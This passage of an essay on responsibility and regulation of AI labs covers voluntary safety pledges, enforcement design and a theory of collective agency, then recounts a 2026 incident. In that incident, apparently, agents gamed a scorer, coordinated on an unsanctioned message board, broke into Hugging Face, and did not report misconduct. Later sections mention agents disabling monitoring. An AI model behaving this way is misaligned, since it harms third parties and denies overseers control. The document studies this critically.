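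Another reply is that every lab can reason this way. Suppose both labs go ahead and cause 48 million in harm. Each says its own step added only 8 million, given what the other was doing, and nobody accepts responsibility for the remaining 32 million. An argument that excuses everyone is a bad one. Five board members could make a similar argument by each saying their vote for a dangerous release made no difference.

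The arithmetic is still correct despite the reply. If the rival really is reckless, a lab that holds back alone gives up 10 million to prevent 8 million in harm, and it is hard to insist that the lab must do so. But it can try to change the rival's behaviour by offering a joint limit that each side can check or by supporting a law that binds both. If it has done neither, it cannot blame competition for its decision not to hold back.

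OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common capability limits and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, welcomes the proposal but doubts that a handful of companies can make it work, because a company with stricter standards than its rivals falls behind.

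Anthropic's record on legislation is disputed. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and read as if business interests had won out over safety. A company might also propose a weak bill because it thinks a strong one cannot pass. But a law too weak to restrain its rivals would not solve the problem labs cite when they say they can't slow down alone.

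### Responsible Care

The chemical industry has a much longer record of self-regulation than the AI industry. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989, the main American trade association for chemical manufacturers adopted Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public or the government distrusts, which suggests that reputation was an important motive.

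The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify the results firms had to achieve. For example, a firm had to keep reducing its waste, but it set its own target and could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each firm graded itself once a year, and no outsider had to check the result. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

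In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They followed 3,606 American plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that plants had to file with the government. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry. The programme included 130 of these firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

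The members were larger and better known than other firms, and dirtier for their size and type of business. After the programme began, they reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. A stricter analysis of how each firm changed when it joined or left found no significant effect. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying the programme did harm, but more confident that it did not help.

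The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period. Progress sped up after 1990, but only among firms outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that critics may have turned their attention to those firms. They also think membership can hide carelessness, because outsiders find it harder to tell a careful firm from a careless one when both have signed the same code.

King and Lenox did not measure accidents, and members may have reported their emissions more accurately than other firms, which would make them look dirtier by comparison. But the results still count against the hope that a code without penalties will spread new values through an industry. If this happened in the programme's first six years, it had no visible effect on emissions.

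Self-regulation seems to have worked better in nuclear power. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who found that the American industry's own safety institute was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute dealt with fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them. It also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice showed the commission its assessment of a member company, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

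King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from informed outsiders. Two industries are not much evidence for a general rule, but King's later work supports their conclusion. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance.

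### What AI companies did after their pledges

King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's promise because the law required firms to report their emissions. Researchers who study AI companies mostly have to rely on what the companies choose to publish. In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights, and reporting publicly on capabilities and risks.

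*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on their commitments using 30 yes-or-no indicators and evidence each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for the security of model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company had broken it. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish such evidence. Labs also have good reason to keep details of their defences private, since publishing them could help thieves. Some of the companies hardly develop models, so the promise to protect weights barely applied to them. The 17% figure therefore probably understates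 the companies' security.

But if nobody can check whether a company has kept a promise, its reputation doesn't depend on keeping it. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House set up no way to monitor the commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, received the six highest scores. These prominent companies have reputations to protect, but they can also afford more people to write safety reports. The scores do not show how much the pledges changed the companies' behavior, since the companies might have done the same things anyway.

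At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies also promised to publish safety frameworks, which consist mainly of if-then commitments. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices found across all twelve would have scored only 52%. Most companies did not specify how much risk they would accept or which capabilities would make them pause development. The scores rate only the documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests.

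### Promises that companies can rewrite

Anthropic published one of the first such frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company made a potentially very expensive promise to pause training more powerful models if it could not meet the policy's safety standards for them.

The company has since revised the policy several times. In May 2025, it narrowed the security standard for its next level of models, so that the standard no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. About a week later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. In February 2026, version 3 of the policy dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors were doing. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe.

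That is the argument from competition, plus the claim that a careful lab reduces the harm by participating. Other labs had already made their commitments depend on what their rivals did. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to say so publicly. Google DeepMind also wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

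A lab that cares about harm to others, but not enough to hold back alone, would make its promises conditional in this way. So would a selfish lab that expected to have to keep an expensive promise soon. Anthropic deserves credit for giving its reasons in public, though it could hardly have dropped its best-known promise in secret. It also mentioned the lack of progress on safety legislation in Washington. If labs had made strict promises partly because they expected a law to bind their rivals soon, we would expect them to loosen those promises when no law came.

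Outsiders therefore cannot treat these frameworks as binding. A lab can also hold back without a promise to do so, as Anthropic did when it delayed in November 2026 after giving up its promise to pause. A framework may be most useful for forcing a lab to explain itself when it changes its mind.

Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and justify any important change. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is far too small to deter the selfish lab in the example above. It might have more influence on a lab whose staff already want to follow the rules and need an argument to use against their managers.

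### The enforcement pyramid

A regulator usually cannot tell whether a company has a conscience. If it treats every company as selfish, it spends a lot on inspections and may offend those that would have cooperated. If it treats every company as conscientious, the selfish ones will exploit it. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a way to deal with both kinds of company.

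The regulator starts with persuasion. It explains what is wrong, asks the company to fix it, and assumes that the company is willing. If that fails, it sends a formal warning, then moves on to fines, criminal prosecution, suspending the company's licence and finally revoking it permanently. If the company reforms, the regulator becomes lenient again. Ayres and Braithwaite draw this as a pyramid because most cases should end at the wide base, where the regulator only has to talk.

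The penalties at the top matter even if the regulator rarely uses them, because a company takes a regulator more seriously if it can close the company down. So cooperation at the base does not prove that a company has good values, since it may only fear the next step. The regulator does not need to know the company's motive, because persuasion can work on a company that cares about the harm, and a company that doesn't care will eventually be penalized.

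The design also makes companies less likely to treat a fine as a price. Parents at the Haifa day-care centres paid the same 10 shekels each time, however often they were late. Under the pyramid, the regulator tells a company from the start that its conduct is wrong, and imposes a harsher penalty if the company keeps paying the fine and carrying on.

AI is a difficult case for this approach. The pyramid suits a regulator that sees many small violations and has time to respond to each. If a single release could cause a catastrophe, the regulator cannot wait until afterward and begin with persuasion. It has to start higher up the pyramid, for instance by requiring approval before release. Violations inside a lab are also hard to detect. And a government that relies on a few labs for economic or military advantage may never be willing to close one, in which case the threat of closure will not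 deter labs that know this.

### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

American policy in late 2026 was mostly at the base of the pyramid. On 29 September, technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who called the one-page document "morally binding". According to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, under the accord companies should bring in an external auditor, make an independent board committee responsible for oversight, monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and have an internal team check that these controls work.

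The Accord initially had no deadlines. In December, the White House announced some for SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The pledges remain voluntary, and no deadline applies to the audits themselves.

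Trump also praised the industry's capacity for "tremendous self-policing". *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a Newsweek commentary that objected to using morality as a form of regulation because "morality" is perhaps the last word one associates with corporate boardrooms. The commentary expresses the incentive view, under which a "morally binding" commitment is not binding. The phrase makes sense if a lab can be a moral agent, but moral agents also break promises, so someone still has to check whether the lab keeps its commitments.

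The auditors are an improvement on Responsible Care, which had none, but the two schemes are otherwise alike. The companies write their own minimum standards, and the auditors assess whether the controls work as intended, which may mean only as the company intended. Wheeler (2026) similarly complains in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that developers remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The auditors also report to the board of the company that hired them, and their findings can't affect the company's reputation unless someone publishes them.

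Meeting the December deadline will be weak evidence of good faith, because hiring an auditor costs a large lab very little. Better evidence will come from how a lab responds when an auditor finds that the controls on a valuable model don't work and a competitor is about to launch.

The Accord might still work if companies expected a failure to lead to something worse. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force. Congress had so far been slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) notes that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. In a letter to Senate leaders that month, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organisations argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them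 to".

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that were before Congress by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table arranges the main measures roughly as a pyramid, starting from the base.

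| Step | Measure | In force in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | White House Accord | Yes, but voluntary |
| Compulsory audits and incident reports | FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | No |
| Developer liable for its models' unintended actions against third parties | SAFE AI Act | No |
| Government can block a dangerous model | All three bills | No |
| No release without approval | MONITOR Act | Not by law |

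The last row needs a qualification. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. But the administration's framework for reviewing frontier models was voluntary, and in September ARI and others asked the president to publish it. A secret framework works poorly as the top of a pyramid, because labs can't tell what would make the government act and the public can't judge whether it has acted fairly.

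The bills differ in how much they rely on companies to regulate themselves. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, in which a developer's duties depended on its size. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. With access from inside, these evaluators would be much closer than a hired auditor to the informed outsiders King and Lenox have in mind. However, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, and until then only the Accord and state laws would restrain labs.

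### Which measures depend on the view of companies

Legislators can pass most of these measures without deciding whether companies are moral agents, but some policies make sense only under one answer to that question.

| Measure | If a lab can be a moral agent | If a lab responds only to incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits with published results | Directors learn what they need to judge well | The lab is more likely to be caught |
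| Protection for whistleblowers | Moral objections can reach people who would otherwise not hear them | Hiding a violation becomes harder |
| Approval before release | Stops a lab that has underestimated the harm | Works even if the lab could never pay for the harm |
| Limits that bind every competitor | A careful lab can hold back without losing to a reckless one | Every lab faces the same penalty |
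| A pledge that nobody checks | May hold if the lab means it | Useless |
| A fee for skipping safety tests, with no blame attached | Sells permission to do wrong | Sensible if the fee is high enough |

The case is strongest for limits that bind every competitor, because they help with both problems in the competition calculation. Some labs would hold back if they knew their rivals would too, and binding limits give them that assurance. Selfish labs face a penalty if they break the limits. But this works only if someone can verify that rivals are complying, including those in other countries.

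Relying on a pledge that no one checks means betting on the lab's values. Supporters of the incentive view would accept a pledge if it were public and easy to check, since the lab could then lose customers by breaking it, but the lab would then be keeping the pledge to protect its reputation. They can also accept the pyramid's lenient first steps as a way to save money on enforcement. They cannot accept Ayres and Braithwaite's reason for those steps, which is that some companies will do the right thing because someone has shown them that it is right.

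The two views differ most clearly on fees. Suppose a regulator estimates that skipping a certain test causes $40 million in expected harm, and lets any lab skip it for a fee of $40 million. On the incentive view, this is close to ideal, because a lab will pay only if skipping the test is worth more to it than the expected harm. Someone who thinks labs can do wrong will ask whether the people at risk consented. The fee may also replace the staff's own scruples, which would be a serious loss if the regulator's estimate were too low.

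## When a system of AI agents counts as one agent

A regulator can tell who and what belongs to a lab because the lab has a charter, a board and a payroll. A system of AI agents may have none of these, and its members may run for only a few days, hand work to one another and find their own partners. It is unclear whether such a system is ever an agent itself, rather than just a collection of separate agents.

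*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test for collective agency based only on what a group does. On this account, a group is a collective agent if treating it as one rational actor with a goal correctly predicts its behaviour. Philosophers usually look instead for the procedures by which a group forms its judgements, which is difficult if nobody wrote any. The paper's main concern is safety. Several simple AI systems might together form an agent with goals and abilities that none of them has alone, and someone who checked each system separately could miss it.

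### Predicting a group without its members

The test is a version of Dennett's intentional stance, made stricter because almost any past behaviour fits some goal. If a flock of birds has landed in a field, an observer can say that the flock wanted to be there. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore ask whether predictions based on the supposed goal still hold after an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the circumstances, such as putting a scarecrow in the field.

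The observer needs two models. The detailed one contains every member, with its own options and goals. The simple one replaces several members with a single actor. A translation connects the two. One part of it, τ, turns what the members do into what the group does. The other part, ω, turns a change in the members' circumstances into a change in the single actor's circumstances. The simple model passes if, for every change *y* that the translation covers,

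τ(what the members do after *y*) = what the single actor does after ω(*y*)

Where chance plays a part, both sides must give every outcome the same probability.

The single actor must also be rational, which normally means that it always picks the option with the highest expected value for its goal, given what everyone else is doing. By this standard, even a stone is perfectly rational if its goal is to value all outcomes equally. The definition of a *non-trivial* agent therefore adds that it must act differently in at least two sets of circumstances.

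### Two programs that act as one

The first example is a common design for programs that learn from rewards. An *actor* chooses actions, and a *critic* predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor aims only to choose actions for which the critic predicts high reward, and the critic aims only to predict accurately. The pair seems to pursue the reward even though neither part aims at it.

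Suppose an online shop uses such an actor-critic pair to choose between two advertisements. The first gets clicks from 20% of the visitors who see it, and the second from 70%. Visitors who click buy something 90% of the time, and the others 10%. An accurate critic predicts sales to 26% of visitors with the first advertisement and 66% with the second, so the actor shows the second. Then the shop redesigns the first advertisement, and 80% of visitors click on it. The critic raises its prediction for that advertisement to 74%, and the actor switches to it. Someone who had never heard of actors and critics, but assumed that a single agent wanted sales, would have predicted both choices.

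Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this works for any change to the equivalents of the click rates and purchase rates. Their proof explains a puzzle from earlier research. When researchers analysed the two programs separately, neither seemed to have any incentive to influence what happens between the action and the reward (here, the visitor's behaviour), even though the system as a whole does. An inspector who cleared the actor and the critic separately could therefore still have approved a system that manipulates visitors.

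The single-agent model doesn't include the critic, so an observer can't use it to predict what happens if a hacker tampers with the critic's predictions. The actor would follow the false predictions and sales would fall. So whether the pair counts as one agent depends on which changes the observer is considering. The same is true of a company, which looks much less like a rational profit maximiser if its accountants lie about its finances.

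### Shared goals and fixed rules

AI agents that share a goal do not automatically form one agent. Suppose two AI agents exchange files and can each use an old format or a new one. Both score 2 points if they both use the new format, 1 if they both use the old one, and nothing if their formats differ. If both are using the old format, neither gains by switching alone, so they may stay with it. A single agent in control of both would always choose the new format, so modeling the pair as one agent gives the wrong prediction if they stay with the old one. The prediction would be right if each agent chose its format assuming that the other would adapt. In Jørgensen and colleagues' version of this example, the goal is the same in both cases, and whether the pair is a collective agent depends on how each member reasons about the other.

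They also prove that if no member of a group ever changes its way of acting in response to a change in circumstances, the group, like its members, is not a non-trivial agent in their sense. For example, a building might be full of thermostats that each turn on the heating below 19 degrees. They react to the temperature, but always by the same rule. If a plumber connected the pipes so that turning on the heating cooled the rooms, the thermostats would keep turning it on. An agent that wanted warm rooms and knew about the pipes would stop, but no grouping of the thermostats would be such an agent.

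The theorem requires that every change in the simple model correspond to some change among the members, and that the simple model not merge situations that the detailed model separates. If it did merge them, a group could seem to change its behaviour when only the mix of situations had changed.

A result like this could help with *debate*, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. Debate fails if the debaters secretly work together, and a proof that they cannot form a collective agent would rule that out. But the theorem covers only members that never adapt. Agents built on language models often change their plans when they learn something new, so the theorem does not apply to them.

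### Five countries and three ways of voting

Jørgensen and colleagues then measured how close a group comes to being an agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizen *i* of country *c* has the utility

*U* = *a·q* − *b·q*² − *d·Q*²

where *q* is the country's own pollution, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from citizen to citizen. So every citizen gains something from the country's own pollution, up to a point, and loses from the world's. The researchers then lowered *a* for some citizens, as a tax or a campaign might do, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with a formula of the same form.

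The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to translate the citizens' new preferences into the country's preferences, and tested it on 500 others. They compared its average error with that of a baseline that always predicts the pollution levels from before any change.

| Voting method | Error when each country is one agent | Error of the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
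| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves method (VCG), citizens report their preferences, the country chooses the level with the greatest total benefit, and payments make it in everyone's interest to report honestly. The sum of the citizens' formulas has the same form as the country's formula, so the country is exactly an agent. The small remaining prediction error comes from the network's imperfect learning. Under median voting, the country adopts the middle vote. There is no proof that this makes the country an agent, but the network's predictions are still good.

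Under the third method, a citizen drawn by lot decides for the whole country. The citizen is as rational as any other, but the country's goals change with every draw, so no single set of preferences fits it. Part of the error is unavoidable because nobody can predict a lottery. A country with a permanent dictator would pass the test easily, but its goals would just be the dictator's. This was also the worry about labs that one founder controls.

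The simulation is a proof of concept, designed to be simple more than realistic. But the citizens were the same under all three methods, so whether they formed a collective agent depended on how the country combined their votes. List and Pettit would expect this, although they reached their view by examining how groups work internally.

### Why passing is not enough for blame

Jørgensen and colleagues do not claim that agency consists only of goal-directed behaviour, and they do not discuss blame. The actor and critic pass the researchers' test perfectly but lack the moral judgement that blame requires. If one of the shop's advertisements were for a fraudulent loan, the pair would show it whenever it sold better than the others, because neither program could treat the fraud as a reason not to.

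Failing the test doesn't excuse a group either. People often act against their own goals. A committee that changes course every week may be to blame for ignoring a warning, even if treating it as a rational actor doesn't help predict what it will do. The test is more useful for finding out whether a group has a goal that its members lack, which is worth knowing even if the group, like a thermostat, can't be blamed for what it does.

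### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case for trying both tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI studying more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote out as they worked.

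OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises and meant each agent to work alone. Perhaps 30 to 40% of the exercises were unintentionally impossible to solve in the permitted way. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages in the same place. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this unsanctioned message board.

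Most of the work on the board was meant to make the automated scorer pass exercises that nobody could solve. The agents had read a paper about the exercises and concluded that the scorer would check how they got their answers. OpenAI was not running any such check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around it. A false belief could therefore spread through the board and organise a lot of work.

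The agent that started the board soon passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same exercise and more computing time left. The newcomer became a coordinator. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the recipients often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. But other agents led the attack on Hugging Face.

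The agents also developed rules. An agent could be the "owner" of a shared resource, post HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, or post VETO to block a proposal. In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. A teammate had a copy but hesitated, because only the owner was supposed to replace the file. The teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

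The rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite its HOLD. On 13 July, after a case of mistaken identity, agents began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. But at least one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

Some agents risked failing their own exercises to get information for the rest. Coordinators sent recruiters to find agents that had little computing time left and persuade them to try experiments that might end their runs. One agent, KAM1196A, agreed at first, writing in its reasoning, "We should obey collective," but then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another agent told it to "please honor commit", and it seems to have given in, although METR did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

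### Why they joined the attack

On 11 July, an agent reported a way into some of Hugging Face's systems. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose quickly from about 20% to over 90%, and about 700 took part in all. METR had AI systems label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, with several motives allowed per agent. Ninety-seven were seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 were seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Only 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the collective.

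Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another wondered whether it was ethical. METR found that such doubts rarely changed what an agent did. But one agent concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another continued the attack but chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered telling a human about the misconduct, but none did.

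These findings have unusual weaknesses, which METR describes at length. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. It also admits that fear of discouraging other labs from inviting investigators influenced some of its wording.

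The most serious problem is that three people could not read so much material, so they left most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also powered about 5% of the attackers. These assistants made mistakes that took a while to find, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. METR warns that the assistants may have made the attackers look more coordinated than they were, which is a reason to trust the message counts more than the accounts of teamwork.

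### Was the message board one agent?

Nobody has applied the causal test to these agents by changing their circumstances and comparing the results with a prediction. That is now hard to do because about 95% of the attackers ran on a single unreleased model, which OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted. But the agents' circumstances did change several times during the incident, and their reactions are some evidence.

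The agents moved their resources to Hugging Face within hours of a way in appearing, as a single actor trying to beat the scorer would have. They also learned from mistakes as a single actor would. When one agent tried a risky experiment and never came back, others posted warnings not to repeat it, and the agents on the board became more cautious. But they also overwrote each other's work, and some had to persuade others to keep a promise, which would not happen with a single actor.

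The agents' quick reaction to good news is weaker evidence of a group agent than it looks. When it starts to rain in a crowded square, hundreds of people open their umbrellas at once without forming one. The agents on the board were mostly copies of one model with similar exercises and the same false belief about the scorer. Each had its own reason to want what Hugging Face might hold, and would probably have gone after it on hearing the news even if none of them had cared about the others.

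The agents that risked their own runs are harder to explain this way, but many of them thought the scorer would fail them whatever they did, so they had little to lose. One that had plenty of computing time left reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that had invented one kind of experiment cancelled its own attempt minutes before finishing because it judged the risk to its exercise too high. A better test would be to give some agents exercises they could pass honestly and see whether they still took such risks for the others.

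By the philosophical test, the board had some of what a group agent needs. Its members kept a shared record of what they believed, and hundreds of them worked towards a shared goal. Some of its conventions also lasted longer than the agents that invented them, since a later wave of agents found the board and started signing their messages too.

The board had no settled way of deciding anything as a whole. The clearest example is the attack on Hugging Face. One agent reported its discovery, another reproduced it, a third posted an alert and made a place to organise the work, and hundreds of others joined in. The board never decided to attack in the way a company's directors decide to build a plant. Björnsson and Hess allow a company's commitments to arise informally, so the lack of a vote doesn't rule out a commitment by the board. But something must make a commitment the group's own, and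 here it is hard to find anything except that most members were doing the same thing.

Membership was just as loose, since any agent that found the board could post on it, and agents dropped out when their runs ended. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not determine. They included all eleven agents that METR ranked as the attack's most important coordinators, and the attack faded. A company that lost all its managers in one night would also be in serious trouble, but it would have rules about who could appoint new ones.

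Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, gives a more generous reading. He distinguishes the message board, which only stores text, from the social order that developed on it, which he calls the Board. The Board persisted and had specialised roles. Above all, agents treated what came from it as a reason to act, even against their own interests. Grinbaum borrows the term "self-transcendence" for this loop, in which members create an order together and then face it as an external constraint. He concludes that the Board was "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation".

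This seems about right, although the loop is common and does not require a group agent. As Grinbaum notes, a queue also constrains the people in it, and nobody thinks a queue has goals. The small teams on the board are better candidates for group agency than the board itself. The team with the missing file had a few known members, an owner, a rule about who could replace the file and a way to decide what to do when the owner was absent. While it lasted, that team was organised more like a company than the 1,200 agents around it were.

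### The agents, the Board or OpenAI

Some of the agents came surprisingly close to meeting the definition of a moral agent. In one episode, an agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to private data, and asked the other agents to consent or veto. A second agent vetoed the idea because it would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access, and the first agent dropped it. So a consideration that sounds moral changed what happened. The agent that refused to join the attack also shows that refusing was possible.

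But the second agent had probably taken part in the attack itself, which makes this a strange place to draw the line, though people do similar things, like a burglar who refuses to rob a church. An agent might also say the same things and show the same restraint because its training penalised anything that looks like manipulating people, without understanding why manipulation is wrong. Grinbaum treats the written reasoning as a record of the reasons agents gave, not as a reliable account of what caused their behaviour. And since OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, some of them may have mistaken another agent's request for a legitimate instruction. The evidence is too weak to say that any of them deserves blame.

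The case against the Board as a whole is weaker still. A veto could stop one email, but the agents had no procedure by which an objection could stop the attack, so the Board could not have weighed the moral reasons against it. Grinbaum also denies that the Board was a responsible person. He points out that journalists quickly gave the story a main character, with headlines about a "rogue AI collective". An ancient Jewish text describes two hundred angels who swear an oath on Mount Hermon to sin together, because their leader is afraid of being the only one punished. Grinbaum expects people to retell the Hugging Face attack in the same way, with a leader and a founding moment, although the first message on the board was only a request for help. He warns that once people blame the collective, they may scrutinize those who designed, deployed and supervised the agents less closely.

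OpenAI is the strongest candidate. According to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, OpenAI told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. OpenAI also had a warning on 4 July, when the agents' heavy activity caused an outage in one of its internal systems. It opened a security investigation the next day and paused some tests, then approved a restart on 7 July, according to METR. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. How much blame OpenAI deserves depends largely on how much of this its staff understood when they approved the restart, and METR did not investigate the company's safeguards.

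OpenAI was also slow to notice the intrusion. Hugging Face detected and stopped it by itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that somebody had already alerted the FBI by the time OpenAI noticed. A company that starts tens of thousands of hacking agents without watching them closely has given up control it could have kept.

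American states have treated the attack as OpenAI's doing. The Iowa Attorney General, speaking for a coalition of states, called the model a "powerful tool" and said that OpenAI had managed the test badly. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena over the company's lack of oversight and safeguards. "Tool" is an odd word for something that can veto an email on ethical grounds, but the states' argument does not depend on it, because OpenAI can be at fault for how it ran the test even if its agents were more than tools.

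California went further and sued on 16 November. It is suing the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company the foundation oversees, under its laws against unfair competition and public nuisance (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

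The complaint also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public. It alleges that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If OpenAI hid the rest on purpose, that would be a separate wrong from any carelessness about the tests, and no AI agent would have committed it. The gap might have an innocent explanation, such as different definitions of an incident, and no court has tested the allegation yet.

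OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. The first part may be a fair complaint about how the state chose its defendant, but it is a poor defence against the charge that the attack was foreseeable, because if every major lab knew that agents sometimes behave like this, OpenAI knew it too. The second part is stronger, since OpenAI took on a burden it could have avoided when it invited METR in and gave it over a thousand transcripts. But it did so after the attack, which cannot show that the company took enough care beforehand.

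The civil penalties are small for a company of OpenAI's size. The state asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people OpenAI misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. The court orders it seeks may matter more, since they would require OpenAI to stop the unlawful practices and remove the danger. The state says in its complaint that the danger continues, citing OpenAI's report in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to disable monitoring.

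## Why aligned AI agents can form a misaligned team

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are poor evidence of how working in a group affects well-behaved agents, because they may not have been well behaved to begin with. OpenAI had used models that were less likely to refuse hacking requests, as Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. A cleaner test is to give the same task to one copy of an ordinary model and to a team of copies, and compare the results.

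### The same model alone and in an organisation

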